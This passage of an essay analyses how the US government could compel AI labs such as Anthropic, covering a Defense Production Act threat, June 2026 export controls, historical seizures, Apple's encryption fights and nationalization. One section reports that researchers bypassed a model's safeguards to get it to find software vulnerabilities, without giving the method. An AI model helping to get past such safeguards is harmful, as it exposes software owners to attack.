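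Competition may have pushed the companies in opposite directions. OpenAI could win government work that Anthropic was about to lose. Anthropic sold itself as the careful lab, and if it had given way in public, it might have lost employees and customers who had chosen it for that reason. Complying may therefore have been unusually bad for its business. Its motives are hard to untangle because both its principles and its brand gave it reason to refuse.

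## Government orders that work whatever a company's finances

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the loss of customers and also threatened to make its refusal illegal. A government that can order a company to comply doesn't need leverage from shares, contracts or taxes, and founders with 50.1% of the vote still have to obey the law. If officials can always issue an order when financial pressure fails, patient investors and a large cash reserve only delay compliance.

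Some government orders work whatever a company's finances, which is the most serious objection to the argument that capital structure affects whether a refusal holds. Events in June 2026 seem to support this objection. Anthropic reportedly refused the Trump administration's request to take its newest model off the market, then took it down within hours of receiving an order.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

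The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the power agencies use most is the priority order, which moves the government to the front of a supplier's queue. If Alder has promised its spare computing capacity to a bank, a priority order makes Alder serve the Pentagon before the bank.

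Hegseth already had Claude and wanted different terms, so priority over other customers would not have helped him. He needed broader powers in the same section of the Act, which let the president make a company accept a contract and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

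| Possible order to Anthropic | The government's argument | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the military first | Agencies do this routinely | None to speak of |
| Supply Claude without the contract's restrictions | It is the same model on new terms, and the Act lets the president set conditions | Anthropic sells no such product to anyone |
| Retrain Claude to remove its restrictions | The Act's definition of "services" covers developing critical technology | This is a new product, and the order might also compel speech |

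The government's power under the Act depends largely on whether it can force a company to make something the company doesn't already sell. Some agencies have assumed that it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly in the law. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, but the Department can override both exceptions.

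Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought neither side was certain to win on the contract restrictions, and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government. That seems right, particularly since Judge Lin later found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Without the policy, the military could have run exactly the same model the next day. An order to retrain the model would have been much harder for the government to defend, because Anthropic would have had to build something it objected to.

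Ignoring a valid order would have been a crime. The Act's maximum fine is $10,000, a trivial amount for an AI lab, but the Act also allows up to a year in prison. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days.

By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favor of the supply-chain-risk designation, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Doubts about the law may have been one reason. Officials would also have had trouble explaining why the military needed a model that they were calling a security risk. Baker has observed that a power like this can get a company to comply without anyone invoking it, but Anthropic let the deadline pass while the threat was still open.

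### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it announced that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

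The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, reporting that in the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including several much weaker ones.

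(Amazon's large stake in Anthropic evidently didn't stop the report from reaching the government. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, relays both the charitable view, that Amazon was alarmed by what it saw, and the cynical one, that Amazon also sells rival models.)

On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

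Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded access to powerful models before release, warn it quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, and the company presented the promises as its own proposals, so it is hard to say how much of it was a condition of getting Fable back.

The government's stated concern was that Anthropic's limits on cyberattacks were too weak. It did not involve autonomous weapons or surveillance, and the company ended up restricting Fable more.

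Not everyone believes the stated reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other theories: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of Mythos with a South Korean telecom company without the White House's permission, and that the administration was escalating the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth welcomed the news, writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. That difference in treatment is suspicious, but there is no public sign that anyone offered to lift the controls if Anthropic dropped its military restrictions, and the company still had both restrictions when Fable came back.

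Export controls would be a clumsy way to remove a usage restriction, because they can stop a lab from selling a model but can't make it supply one to the Pentagon. An official would have to withhold an export license until the lab dropped the restriction. The lab would lose revenue for as long as it refused, so its finances would affect how long it could keep refusing.

### Whether this is licensing

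OpenAI was more accommodating. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had identified to officials. OpenAI objected at the time that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

Several think tanks argue that this amounts to licensing, because a lab now knows that if it ignores a request to delay its model, the Commerce Department may make it withdraw the model, so it will wait for permission even though no law requires it to. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this case from the left and describes the June controls as an implicit threat to every later model. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the result "a licensing system in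 disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had expressed much the same view by the day of OpenAI's limited release.

Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary program for testing powerful models. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House finalized the program's framework in August but had not released it when CBS News reported on it that fall.

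The denial is correct as a statement of law, but less convincing as a description of what a lab's executives now have to consider before a launch. They would have more reason to ignore a request if they expected to defeat in court the order that might follow, and the legal basis for the June letter was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members didn't think the law already covered it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, but the Department withdrew the controls after eighteen days, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide.

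### Smith & Wesson and the steel mills

In 1918 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson was producing revolvers for the US Army and refused to employ union members. The National War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes, ruled against the company. Smith & Wesson rejected the ruling, which the board had no legal power to enforce, but it could not stop the War Department from taking over the factory late that summer and running it until after the war.

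Nobody could outvote the Wesson family, which owned the company, and the Army badly needed its revolvers. Neither fact protected the company, because the government could put its own managers in charge of the same machines without changing the owners' minds.

On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no power to do this without authorization from Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it.

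The mills had to submit to the seizure for most of those eight weeks, but their own executives kept running them, so waiting for the ruling did not ruin them. They won because Truman had seized them without statutory authority. The Defense Production Act did contain a seizure power in 1952, but Truman's lawyers called it too cumbersome to use, and Congress let it lapse the following year. The case would be of limited help to an AI lab, because an order under the Act has a statute behind it. Anthropic could rely on the case only by showing that an order went further than Congress had allowed.

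### Apple in America and Britain

In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused and asked her to cancel the order. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York soon rejected a similar request in a drug case. The day before the California hearing in late March, the government said someone else might be able to open the phone. The government then got into the phone and dropped the case.

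Apple held out for about six weeks against an order with a weak legal basis. Nobody knows whether it would have held out against a Supreme Court ruling. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows it to compel companies.

Britain had a stronger law. In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud data encrypted so that even Apple could not read it. Apple refused to build a way in, but it could not keep selling the product in Britain on its own terms. It stopped offering that level of encryption to new users there and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to back down after pressure from Washington. By October the press was reporting a second order,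 limited to British users.

Apple could withdraw one feature from one foreign country without losing much. An American AI lab could do the same in Britain, but it can hardly withdraw from the United States, and it would not have the US government's help in resisting a US order.

### What money can buy against an order

Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI only partly supports the usual reply to this objection, which is that companies can challenge an order's legal authority in court, and that cash, patient owners and varied sources of revenue determine how long they can fight. Apple had more than $200 billion in cash and investments and customers all over the world, so the FBI could not outlast it financially. But six weeks of litigation costs a tiny fraction of that, and many poorer companies could have afforded it. Apple also had no controlling founder, so special voting rights played no part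 in its refusal.

Money matters more for very small companies. In 2013 the FBI wanted the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small email service that Edward Snowden had used. A judge fined Lavabit $5,000 a day for not handing them over in usable form. Its owner gave in after two days and shut the service down. He lost his appeal largely because he had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court, where he had at one point appeared without a lawyer. A company with a good legal department would probably have avoided that mistake. But even Apple would eventually run out of money if its fines doubled every week, as the government threatened to do with Yahoo's.

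The June episode is harder to reconcile with the reply. Anthropic had raised $65 billion two weeks earlier and could have paid for a legal fight, yet it obeyed the same evening. Willful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and executives would have to serve that sentence themselves, however well funded the company was. Anthropic also accepted the principle that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Dario Amodei had argued for it days before the letter arrived, with safeguards against political favoritism.

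A company's finances can still determine whether it can afford to contest an order while obeying it. Suppose an order takes Alder's and Birch's best models off the market, cutting each company's revenue by 60%, to $400 million a year. Alder, with bills of $500 million a year and $400 million in cash, could litigate for four years. Birch, which also has its take-or-pay commitment, would run out of money in less than ten months and have to accept whatever settlement the government offered.

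Anthropic's cash position was like Alder's, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor argued in *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* that the offering added to the pressure, since it is hard to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion while one of the company's main products is unavailable. Bove (2026) made a similar point about Anthropic's reasons for placating Washington in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Neither article shows that the offering changed what Anthropic conceded. Anthropic might have negotiated anyway, since every week without Fable helped its competitors.

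Financial strength helps a company resist an order that is legally doubtful and that it can contest before obeying, as Apple could in 2016. If an order takes effect at once and disobeying it can lead to prison, a strong balance sheet can fund a better lawsuit and a longer legal fight, but it doesn't enable the company to refuse.

### Nationalization

A government could also take over the company. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in Anthropic's S-1. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thought the filing might have missed a more specific risk, that the government could seize control without paying for the business. Both accounts can be right, because a general warning about nationalization need not mention the price.

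The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". In an ordinary company with 100 million shares at $2 each, control would cost $102 million, the price of 51% of the shares. At Anthropic, whoever held both the trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share could choose the entire board. Neither share carries any right to profits. Porcaro doubts that a court would value them at nothing, but the compensation might be far below the value of the company. Other shareholders would sue, though they had bought stock in a public benefit corporation that warned them its trust might act against their financial interests.

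If Porcaro is right, the arrangement that keeps investors from overruling Anthropic's leaders would make the company much easier for a government to capture than an ordinary company with millions of voting shareholders. The steel case suggests that a president would need authority from Congress to seize the company, and Porcaro himself thinks a seizure is unlikely any time soon.

The founders might also be able to undermine a takeover by leaving, since the Class F share disappears once too few of them remain, unless the new owner changed the charter first. The engineers could leave too, unlike the machinery used to make revolvers in 1918. But the models already trained would still run, and a military that only wanted the current Claude without its restrictions might not need the engineers for quite a while.
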